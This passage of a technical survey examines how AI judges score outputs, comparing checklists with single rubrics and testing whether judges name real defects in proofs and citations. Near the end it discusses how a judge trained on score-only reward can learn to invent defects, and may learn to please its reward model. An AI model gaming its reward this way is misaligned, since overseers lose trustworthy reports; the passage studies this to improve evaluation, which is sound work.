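The kettle reply shows how much depends on this arithmetic. Suppose the criterion is whether the reply answers the customer correctly:

| Question | Answer |
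|---|---|
| Does the reply give a deadline? | Yes |
| Does the deadline match the policy? | No |
| Does the reply say who pays the postage? | No |
| Is it right about who pays the postage? | No |

One yes out of four gives a score of 0.25, or 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The reply loses two marks for leaving out the postage, because it can't be right about the postage without mentioning it. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) lets judges skip questions that don't apply. Skipping the last question raises the score to one in three.

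Weights can also change the score. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3 and allows half credit. If the question of whether the deadline matches the policy had a weight of 3 and the other questions had a weight of 1, the kettle reply would score one in six. The judge answers every question correctly in all three cases, but the score ranges from 0.17 to 0.33.

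The checklist can guide the score without determining it. Furuhashi and colleagues had judges fill in the checklist and then give their own overall judgement.

These methods build on several from 2024. InFoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, split each instruction into pass-fail requirements written by people and scored a response by the share it met. CheckEval used handwritten yes-no questions for general qualities such as fluency. In tests on 12 judges, its questions made the judges agree more with one another, but their scores matched human ratings only about as closely as those of other methods. TICK had a language model write two to eight questions for each instruction, and reported that these checklists improved agreement with people.

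### Why more answers could mean less noise

Splitting a judgement could help simply because an average is less noisy than a single answer. Suppose a judge answers n questions about the same quality. Each answer has an error with variance s², and the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r. The error in the average then has a variance of:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors are independent, five questions reduce the variance to 20% of its original size. If their correlation r is 0.3, five questions reduce it to 44%, twenty reduce it to 34%, and adding more can never bring it below 30%. More questions therefore reduce random errors but don't correct a mistake that affects every answer, such as misreading the returns policy.

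Asking each question in a separate call may make the errors less alike. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, separate calls roughly halved the halo effect between sub-scores.

An average also restores some of the detail that a single verdict discards. Ten yes-no answers allow 11 different scores, so fewer outputs tie.

### Evidence that splitting helps

Cho and colleagues compared BinEval's scores with human ratings on three datasets. On SummEval, the news-summary dataset described earlier, BinEval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with the human ratings, the highest of the methods tested. It did best on coherence, consistency and fluency, but on relevance it scored below G-Eval, which has a model reason about the summary and then give one score.

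BinEval also had the best average on Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies that people rated for qualities such as naturalness and engagingness. On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources, it beat G-Eval only narrowly. Cho and colleagues report ordinary correlations of 0.665 and 0.543 for the two sets of news summaries in QAGS.

In the main comparison, BinEval ran on Claude and G-Eval on the older GPT-4, so part of BinEval's lead may come from a better judge. However, NotesByLex reports that BinEval also beat G-Eval when BinEval ran on gpt-oss, a weaker model. BinEval also beat UniEval, which asks a single yes-no question about each quality. UniEval's answers on fluency barely correlated with human ratings, perhaps because nearly every summary was fluent enough to get a yes. Since BinEval and UniEval both use binary answers, BinEval's lead over UniEval is evidence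 for asking several questions rather than for binary answers as such.

Cho and colleagues tried to fix the weakness on relevance by showing a model where its answers disagreed with a reference and having it rewrite the judge's prompt. With human ratings as the reference, the correlation for fluency rose by 0.119. With a stronger model's answers as the reference, the correlation for consistency rose by 0.136. Neither version improved relevance. A judge can check consistency one claim at a time, but judging relevance requires a view of the whole article to decide which parts matter most.

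*Beyond Pointwise Scores* found a larger gain in law. Its method, DeCE, extracts criteria from a reference answer to each legal question, then checks separately whether a response is accurate and whether it covers the required points. DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with experts' judgements, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave a single score. Some of that gain may come from having a list of what a good answer contains rather than from splitting the judgement.

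A fixed list also makes judges agree more. In *OpenBioRQ*, the rank correlation between different judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a checklist of five to eight criteria per question replaced free-form scores on a few abstract qualities. Without the checklist, each judge interpreted these qualities differently. *OpenBioRQ* has not yet compared either set of scores with those of human experts, so the result doesn't show whether the checklist makes scores more accurate.

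In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive judges decide whether chatbot replies met individual criteria from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the majority view of physicians on 79.6% of checks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%. On yes-no checks of students' chemistry answers, the same judges matched a teaching assistant's marks 76–79% of the time.

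These figures are not corrected for chance, and some of the disagreements involve replies that also divided the physicians. Even so, a narrow question is not necessarily easy to judge. The judges disagreed with the majority on between a fifth and a third of the checks, even though HealthBench's criteria had already been refined for an automatic grader.

### One call or many

Reading the whole checklist in one call is cheaper, and Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether it makes a difference. They ran the three judges on 5,003 checks from nine human-labelled datasets. The judge saw a single criterion at a time in one condition, and in the other it read the whole rubric but still answered each criterion separately.

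The study measured both conditions against Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev's answers stayed the same throughout, so they provide an indirect comparison of the two conditions:

| | One criterion per call | Whole rubric in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate cost, GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | $1.00 |
| Approximate cost, Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.50 | $11.50 |
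| Approximate cost, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | $3.40 |
| Comparisons in which Jev was significantly more accurate | 4 of 27 | 4 of 27 |
| Comparisons in which Jev was significantly less accurate | 4 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Judges' answers that repeated Jev's most confident errors | 96.0% | 96.8% |

Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, and the judges did about equally well against Jev either way. The runs were eight days apart, so a model update could have hidden a small difference.

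The last row, which comes from graded criteria, helps explain why separate calls made so little difference. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, they would have repeated only about half of Jev's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. On a set of essays by English learners, for example, the human raters gave one of the top two levels on 36% of the criteria, while Jev and the three judges each did so on at most about 4%. Shared errors like these correspond to a high r in the formula above, which more questions or calls cannot remove.

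Jev also makes long checklists affordable. It answered all nine sets for six cents in 29 seconds, while the fastest of the other judges took over 14 minutes. On the two yes-no datasets, it was significantly more accurate in three of six comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. Sending Jev's uncertain answers to one of the three other judges improved on the best single judge's accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, because the judge receiving them tended to make the same mistakes as Jev.

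### Evidence that splitting hurts

The strongest evidence against splitting comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, gave five models four grading tasks and compared their scores with those of human experts:

- PERSUADE: 235 persuasive essays by school students, with scores from 1 to 6
- HarmBench: 596 model responses to harmful requests, with scores from 0 (refusal) to 3 (full compliance)
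- BioTAQ: 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items
- TwistDNA: 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, with scores from 0 to 6

In the simplest method, "single rubric", the judge received all the instructions in one prompt and gave one score. Dev and colleagues compared this with two easily confused ways of splitting the judgement.

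Their "criteria decomposition" did not use yes-no questions. A model turned the rubric into a hierarchy of criteria and subcriteria, the judge graded each subcriterion on a scale, and a weighted average gave the final score. The table shows the average error as a share of the scale, so lower is better:

| Judge | PERSUADE, single rubric | PERSUADE, decomposed | HarmBench, single rubric | HarmBench, decomposed |
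|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

Splitting the judgement into yes-no checks gave worse results in all ten comparisons, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error rose from about 0.3 to 0.7 points on the four-level scale.

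The "list-of-items" method is much closer to BinEval. The judge checked one required item per call, answered 0 or 1, and software added up the answers. Dev and colleagues used it on the two tasks with well-defined requirements:

| Judge | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
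| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On BioTAQ, the list reduced the error of the three smaller models and slightly increased that of the two larger ones, probably because smaller models lose track of a long list when they have to apply it all at once. The models' errors ranged from 0.120 to 0.263 with a single rubric, but only from 0.136 to 0.155 with the list. The list method's error also fell as the lists got longer, but very few questions had long lists. With only 48 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance.

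On TwistDNA, the list did worse with every model. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend a single rubric by default. They recommend a list of items only for small models or long lists, and only after checking that it helps.

The study left out reasoning models because they are expensive and slow, and their answers are hard to reproduce. All five judges are also much weaker than current models. If the pattern on BioTAQ reflects the judges' capability, stronger judges should gain even less from separate calls, which is consistent with Rao and Callison-Burch's results with newer models.

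### Why the results differ

BinEval and the RAND report conflict partly because they measure success differently. Cho and colleagues used correlation, which is unaffected by how harsh a judge is overall, whereas Dev and colleagues used average error, which is affected by it.

The HarmBench result also involves more than splitting. Dev and colleagues tested having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail while the judge still gave one score. This method's errors on HarmBench ranged from 0.436 to 0.524, higher than those of decomposition for every judge. So a model-written rubric can produce large errors on this task even when the judgement isn't split.

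#### Weights and averages

Dev and colleagues tuned the weights for decomposition on 85 synthetic examples. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote a response meant to deserve a particular score, and the researchers kept it only if another model, o4-mini, gave it that score. This filter favours clear-cut cases. In a trial on synthetic essays with the same number of criteria and subcriteria, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090, compared with 0.142 on real essays. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error was 0.110 on the synthetic essays and 0.180 on the real ones. The synthetic essays were probably easier to grade, and weights that suit them may not suit real ones.

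RAND's published example of a decomposed essay rubric uses tuned weights: 49% for structure and coherence, 28% for critical thinking, 15% for evidence and 8% for language. An essay that earned 6 for structure and 2 for everything else would average about 4. Under the original rubric, a single serious weakness, such as vague reasoning, is enough to put an essay at 2. People who follow that rule and software that takes an average will give this essay different scores even if they score every part the same.

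BinEval weights every check equally, so there are no weights to tune, but a reply can still offset a failure on an important check by passing less important ones. If a shop cares most about the deadline, a reply that gets the deadline wrong shouldn't be able to make up for it by being polite.

#### The wording of the questions

The same example contains a flawed criterion. The original rubric calls for "examples, reasons, and other evidence", but the model that split it up wrote a criterion calling for evidence "from source texts". RAND told its human graders that the essays did not need to refer to any source, so a judge that applied the new criterion literally would wrongly mark down essays that used none. As part of RAND's procedure, human reviewers checked the new criteria and saw no need for changes.

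Questions written by experts can also be ambiguous. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, had five models apply a 21-item checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder. The checklist, GRoLTS, is used to assess how fully researchers report statistical analyses that group people by how they change over time. The models' agreement with the human expert varied from about 10% on one item to nearly 100% on others.

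The item with 10% agreement was whether a paper included plots for each model that the researchers had fitted. The judges tended to give a yes if they found one plot, whereas the expert required all of them. The same could happen with the kettle reply. For "Does the reply answer the customer's questions?", a judge might give a yes because the reply includes the deadline, while a person might give a no because it leaves out the postage.

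The researchers used these disagreements to revise the checklist. They split an item about group sizes into one question about the final model and another about all the models tested. They gave examples of what counts as information about a variable's distribution, and they removed four items, including the one about plots. Kappa across the five models and the expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the expert on individual answers, and how well its total scores ranked the 38 studies:

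| Judge | Kappa, original | Kappa, revised | Rank correlation, original | Rank correlation, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Removing four troublesome items would have raised agreement even if the rewording had no effect. The researchers also tested the revision on the same studies that had revealed the problems, and they matched the expert's original answers to the new items instead of collecting new ones. Kappa was just as high on two new sets of studies, at 0.60 and 0.61, but nobody applied the original checklist to those sets, so these results don't show how much the revision helped.

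Better answers do not guarantee better totals. GPT-5 mini's kappa rose the most, yet its ranking of the studies got worse. With 38 studies, the fall could be due to chance, or its remaining mistakes may have been concentrated in particular studies, where they would add up instead of cancelling out.

Developers can automate some of this revision. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, describes a method called RRD that repeatedly splits coarse questions and removes those that overlap or conflict. RRD also flags questions that favour a weak model's answers, since a good question should usually favour a stronger model's. RRD's developers found that the method made judges more accurate on several open-ended tasks. *Prosa* uses RRD's prompts for writing and answering questions but skips the revision.

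#### The human labels

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether checklists are useful, using GPT-4o and seven smaller models as judges. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. A judge first evaluated each output ten times without a checklist. The researchers compared never using a checklist, always using one, and using one only when the ten judgements were inconsistent.

When the judges picked the better of two responses, using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist. Six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. When the judges scored a single response from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any combination. None of the six ways of writing a checklist was consistently best.

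Noise in the human labels may explain much of that contrast. People agreed on which response was better more than 90% of the time, but their 1-to-5 scores correlated only 0.35 with one another on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones, so no method could agree closely with those scores. The experiment also doesn't test BinEval's approach directly, because the judges gave the final score themselves instead of adding up their answers.

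Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist items one at a time to see which removals brought a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, closer to the human scores. In the checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of items were harmful by this measure, though each had little effect. Yet the researchers read a sample of the harmful items and considered more than 85% of them usable, and most of those matched criteria that people had written for the same task. People seem to score by something other than the criteria they write down. If so, a judge can answer every question correctly and still disagree with the overall human score.

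#### Missing questions

A checklist can also leave out something important, as the first kettle checklist did with postage. Furuhashi and colleagues compared 116 checklist items written by people with 158 written by GPT-4o for the same tasks. More than half had an equivalent in the other list. The items only people wrote mostly concerned the format of the response, while those only the model wrote often covered important things the instructions hadn't mentioned. Combining the lists would leave fewer gaps, but each extra question could cause another false alarm.

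## When a judge lists defects, are they the real ones?

A judge that searches freely for defects can find ones that a checklist omits, but it can also report defects that don't exist. If the output is defective for another reason, the judge's verdict is still correct and earns full credit on a test that scores only verdicts.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

A well-known "proof" that 2 = 1 fails at step 5:

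1. Let a and b be equal, and not zero.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

Step 5 divides by zero because a equals b. Suppose a judge answers "incorrect" but objects to step 3, claiming that subtracting b² from both sides is not allowed. The judge scores 1/1 on its verdict. But its finding precision is 0/1 because the subtraction is valid, and its finding recall is 0/1 because it missed the division by zero.

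Some tests mark only the location of a finding, which gives a third result:

| Judge's reason for answering "incorrect" | Verdict | Location | Location and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: subtracting b² is not allowed | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Step 5: the result should be a − b = b | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Step 5: a − b is zero, so dividing by it is not allowed | Right | Right | Right |

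A judge's stated reason matters most to whoever has to repair the work. If a judge wrongly objected to step 3 of a longer proof that had a fixable error elsewhere, an author who trusted the objection would rewrite a sound step and leave the error in place. Even if the author fixed the real error, the proof would probably still fail because the objection to step 3 would remain.

A judge that makes baseless objections will also catch some defective outputs by luck. Suppose it names the real defect in a share c of defective outputs and, independently, makes a baseless objection to a share f of all outputs. Its verdict is then correct on this share of the defective ones:

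c + (1 − c) × f

If a judge finds the real defect in 50% of defective outputs and independently raises a baseless objection to 20% of all outputs, it fails 60% of the defective ones, and one in six of those fails rests only on a baseless objection. If it raises baseless objections to 50% of outputs instead, it fails 75% of the defective ones, and the proportion rises to one in three. The judge seems to have improved, although it finds no more real defects than before. Testing it on sound outputs would reveal this, because the share it wrongly fails would rise from 20% to 50%.

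### Detecting a flaw and naming it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's models both to tell whether a summary was flawed and to write critiques describing the flaws, then compared the two abilities. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But even large models sometimes detected that a summary was flawed without being able to name the flaw, and the researchers saw little sign of this gap closing as models grew.

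In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a later OpenAI paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code, partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, but the model also reported bugs that did not exist.

The researchers could make CriticGPT more or less thorough. They had it write many critiques of the same code, then picked one using a quality score plus a bonus for each extra passage the critique criticised. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs and reported more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

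Much of the later evidence comes from mathematics, where experts can often agree on exactly which step of an argument fails.

### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored judges on 888 university-level proofs written by language models. Experts with PhD-level training had classified the errors in each proof as fatal, if they invalidate the argument, or recoverable, if a small correction would fix them.

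One of the proofs tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. The error in step 9 is fatal because the proof has by then shown that any shortest curve must be a circle, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number, since squaring any whole number above 1 gives a bigger one, which leaves 1 as the only candidate.

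A finding counts as correct if it points to a step that the experts marked, gives essentially the same reason and fits what the proof says. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the judge's findings with the experts' notes and gives partial credit. For the circle proof, the rules work out as follows:

| Judge's report | Credit |
|---|---|
| Names both errors and adds no significant false ones | 1 |
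| Names the fatal error in step 9 but misses step 5 | 0.75 |
| Names only the sign error in step 5 | 0.5 |
| Answers "incorrect" for a reason the experts did not give | 0.5 |
| Answers "correct" | 0 |

A test that scored judges only on finding the first error would favour the wrong judge here, because it would give full credit for finding the sign error and none for finding the missing existence proof.

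The next table shows five of the 11 judges. The last column is the average credit on flawed proofs, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Sound proofs failed | Flawed proofs failed | Score on flawed proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
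| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 38.7% | 32.0 |

Across all 11 judges, the average score on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2, once the scoring took their reasons into account. The share of flawed proofs for which judges gave the wrong reason could be higher than 12.3%, because a judge with the wrong reason keeps half the credit. It could also be lower, because a judge that names the fatal error but misses a minor one loses a quarter of the credit.

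Under the scoring rules, wrong reasons could account for at most about 25% of flawed proofs, or 43% of the correct fails, if they caused the entire drop. If missed minor errors caused it instead, wrong reasons could account for almost none. For GPT-5.5, which has a false alarm rate of 21%, the formula for lucky catches implies that about one in ten correct fails would rest only on a baseless objection. That assumes the judge objects baselessly to flawed proofs as often as to sound ones, which may be too optimistic if flawed proofs are harder to follow.

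The drop was 18 points for GPT-5.5 but only three for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude rejected about half as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.5, but it gave the wrong main reason for at most about 15% of those it rejected. A team that needs to repair proofs might therefore prefer Claude's shorter list of problems, while a team that only needs to block bad proofs would do better with GPT-5.5, if it can tolerate the false alarms.

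Missed errors were still a larger problem than misplaced ones for most judges. GPT-5.5 passed 112 flawed proofs, including 74 with a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap, and 25 with a structural error, such as an incomplete argument. Only two of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs had mainly structural errors, so a model that rarely makes a certain kind of mistake may still overlook it in work by others. The scores probably understate what judges can do now, because newer models have come out since.

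The comparison with the experts' notes seems dependable, since gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessments in 96.7% of cases. The same model was also one of the weakest judges in the table, so recognising a known error in a report must be far easier than finding it in a proof.

### Strict and lenient matching

Most real papers do not come with a full list of their errors, so Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, looked for mathematicians who had corrected their own work. Their benchmark, ArxivMathGradingBench, consists of 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors later acknowledged. Judges read the uncorrected version of each paper and list the errors they find.

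The researchers tested two methods with GPT-5.4 mini. In the simpler one, the model reads the paper and lists its errors. In the other, "pseudo-formalisation", the model first rewrites the paper's arguments as small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and proof, and then checks each module separately. In a final call, it compares the reported errors with the original paper and removes any that the rewriting introduced.

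Both methods missed about 40% of the known errors, even after the researchers combined the findings from eight runs. Pseudo-formalisation found more of the errors and produced fewer unmatched claims, but it cost about ten times as much ($772 for the whole benchmark, compared with $76).

Both methods also reported several errors per paper that matched nothing on the list. Some of these may be real errors that the authors hadn't noticed or disclosed, so the measured precision of the findings is a lower bound.

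An author's note usually says where the error was, for example "Lemma 5", and may not say what was wrong. The benchmark therefore matches findings by location, and the researchers compared two rules. Suppose the author corrected Theorem 1, whose proof contains Propositions 1.1 and 1.2:

| Judge's finding | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error in Theorem 1 | Match | Match |
| Error in Proposition 1.1 | Match | No match |
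| Error in Theorem 2, which relies on Theorem 1 | No match | No match |

The lenient rule gives a judge credit for naming Proposition 1.1 even if the real error was in Proposition 1.2. The strict rule avoids that mistake but penalises a judge for being more precise than the author. Neither rule checks whether the judge's reason for reporting an error is correct. Barkallah and colleagues used the lenient rule for their main results. On a subset of 35 papers, pseudo-formalisation's lead over the simpler method was larger under the strict rule, so at least the ranking of the two methods did not depend on the choice of rule.

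The researchers also used Hard2Verify, an existing set of 200 competition-level proofs, which follows a different convention. It counts a step as wrong if the step relies on an earlier error. In the proof that 2 = 1, steps 5 and 6 would both be wrong, so a judge that reported only the division by zero would have a recall of one half. This convention suits a judge that has to label every step, but it makes less sense for a list of findings, where one accurate report of an error explains everything that follows from it.

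To test reasons as well as locations, Barkallah and colleagues built a smaller benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, from expert referees' reports on AI-written solutions to research problems. It has 16 proofs, three of them correct, and 24 errors. A finding matches only if it identifies the same specific fault, such as a theorem that the proof applies without meeting one of its conditions. These are the results for one run with GPT-5.5:

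| Method | Finding precision | Finding recall |
|---|---|---|
| List errors directly | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Pseudo-formalisation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

GPT-5.5 also did the matching. The researchers checked eight of the matches by hand and disagreed with two, both of which had wrongly counted in the judge's favour. Eight is too few to estimate an error rate. But if a quarter of all the matches were wrong, the true recall would be about 0.5 rather than 0.66, and the gap between the two methods could easily be smaller than the error in measuring it. Matching by reason is a better test than matching by location, but the matching model is more likely to make mistakes with it.

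### Planted errors that only affect a grade

When researchers plant errors in a solution, they know what a judge should find. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues edited correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to produce 48 solutions for judges to grade. For each one, they chose a target grade from 0 to 7 and inserted errors that should bring the score to that grade under the marking scheme. Logical gaps and misapplied theorems made up 45 of the 71 errors they recorded.

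Two experts then graded the solutions. Their agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Every judge scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and the marking scheme, and the best judge scored 0.53 without them.

These results cover only the judge's grade, not its reasons, although the researchers knew where the errors were. Suppose a planted gap warrants a three-point deduction out of seven. A judge that misses the gap but deducts three points for an imaginary error elsewhere still gives the correct grade of 4 and gets full credit. The 0.70 may therefore overstate how well judges identify the errors. It could also understate this, since a judge might find the gap but deduct a different number of points.

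Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded more than a point too generously on average when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, and about half a point too harshly without them. DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash also became more generous when they had the extra material, both with and without extended reasoning. The flawed solutions were edited copies of the reference, and this close match may have made the changes easy to miss. If so, the test is harder in this respect than grading a student's own work, because a student's wrong proof rarely looks almost identical to the official one.

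### Objections to correct answers

In mathematics, a judge can object to dozens of steps in one proof. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a much narrower error, citing a document after a newer one has replaced it. The same problem arises with amended contracts and regulations, but the main experiment used RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works. The official index records which RFC replaced which, so nobody had to label the answers.

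For each of 48 replacements, they wrote a faulty answer and matched it with three correct ones:

| The answer cites | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The old document, for a date after its replacement | No |
| The new document, for the same date | Yes |
| The old document, for a date before its replacement | Yes |
| A different old document, which a newer one has updated without replacing | Yes |

A judge that flags every old document will catch the faulty answer but also fail the third answer. A judge that flags a document whenever there is a newer one on the same subject will fail the fourth. The fault counts as caught only if the judge names the cited document and gives "replaced" as the reason.

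The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, without any sentence stating that one replaced the other. Shah and colleagues then subtracted the false alarms on updated documents from the catches:

| Judge | Replaced documents caught | Updated documents wrongly called outdated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 79 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 77 points |
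| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 9 of 48 | 58 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 52 points |

Counting a catch only when the judge gave the right reason made almost no difference to the totals. If any objection to a faulty answer had counted, Claude's total would have risen from 37 to 38 and the other judges' totals would have stayed the same. This is probably because each answer cited only one document and had one likely fault, so a judge had little chance of objecting to a faulty answer for the wrong reason.

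The reason mattered much more on correct answers. Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new document, Claude and Gemma to 19 each, and GPT-5.5 to 10. Only one of those 70 cases included an objection that the document was outdated or not yet published. Gemma's complaints were all about content, and the researchers suspect that many of the objections arose because each question used the old document's title. Gemini's false-alarm rate on these answers is therefore almost half if every objection counts, but zero if only objections that the document was outdated count.

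A judge can identify the right defect from weak evidence. Every updated document that a judge wrongly called outdated had nearly the same title as the newer one. GPT-5.5 made this mistake on eight of the 33 pairs with similar titles and on none of the other 15. The judges may be treating similar titles as a sign that one document replaces the other, which often works for RFCs but might not work elsewhere. Some of these mistakes are debatable, because a few of the updates introduced a new version of the protocol that a reader could reasonably prefer.

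#### When the judge finds nothing

Companies might give such a judge a record of which documents are still in force. With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty answers. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed those documents as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected answers each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record | The same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
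|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the incomplete record, the judges missed 77 answers in total and returned no finding for 75 of them, so a reader would have had no sign that the documents and the record disagreed. With the warning, three judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms on updated documents also returned. The judges seem to have gone back to ignoring the record rather than weighing it more carefully.

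Judges failed to report conflicts between the record and the documents partly because they had to pick a reason from a fixed list, and nothing on it covered such a conflict. When the researchers added that option, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 answers, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. A fixed list makes findings easy to match, but it can also prevent a judge from reporting something it has noticed, as can a yes-no question with no "unclear" option.

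Shah and colleagues tried the same approach on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, but their answer key failed its quality checks. The evidence therefore covers only technical standards, and how well it applies to law is uncertain.

### Checking the findings with a second model

A developer who trains a judge only to give correct scores may also teach it to invent defects. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this can happen. Their judge lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score of 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. In the first version, the reward during training depended on the format of the answer and on how close the score was to an expert's:

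reward = format × (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. This formula does not depend on the list of problems. If an expert gave the proof that 2 = 1 a score of 0, a judge that also gave it 0 would earn the full reward of 1, whether it named the division by zero or objected to the subtraction in step 3.

The remedy was "meta-verification", in which a second model reviews the judge's analysis. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. To train this second model, mathematicians rated a set of the judge's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. Its own rating then became part of the judge's reward:

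reward = format × (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|) × rating of the analysis

Because the formula multiplies the terms, a correct score cannot make up for an invented problem. If the second model rated the objection to step 3 as 0, the reward would fall from 1 to 0.

On proofs set aside for testing, the average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change. A test based only on scores would not have shown the improvement. But the ratings came from the second model, which had also supplied the reward during training, so the judge may have learned partly to write analyses that this model rates highly. Shao and colleagues do not report how human experts rated the analyses before and after.

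Kong and colleagues used a similar reward to train a judge and measured its effect on verdicts, with experts' labels as the standard. They compared it with a reward for the verdict alone, on 94 proofs that the judge had not seen in training:

| Training | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |

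Rewarding the reasons helped the judge catch more flawed proofs without failing more sound ones. With so few proofs, though, the difference of about five points between the last two rows is only a few verdicts and could be due to chance.

The two methods also reward different things. Kong and colleagues' second model has the experts' notes on each proof, so it can reduce the reward when the judge misses the fatal error and reports something else. The second model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* has only the proof and the judge's analysis. It can reject an invented problem, but if the judge reports a real minor error and misses a fatal one, the second model can detect the omission only by finding the fatal error itself.

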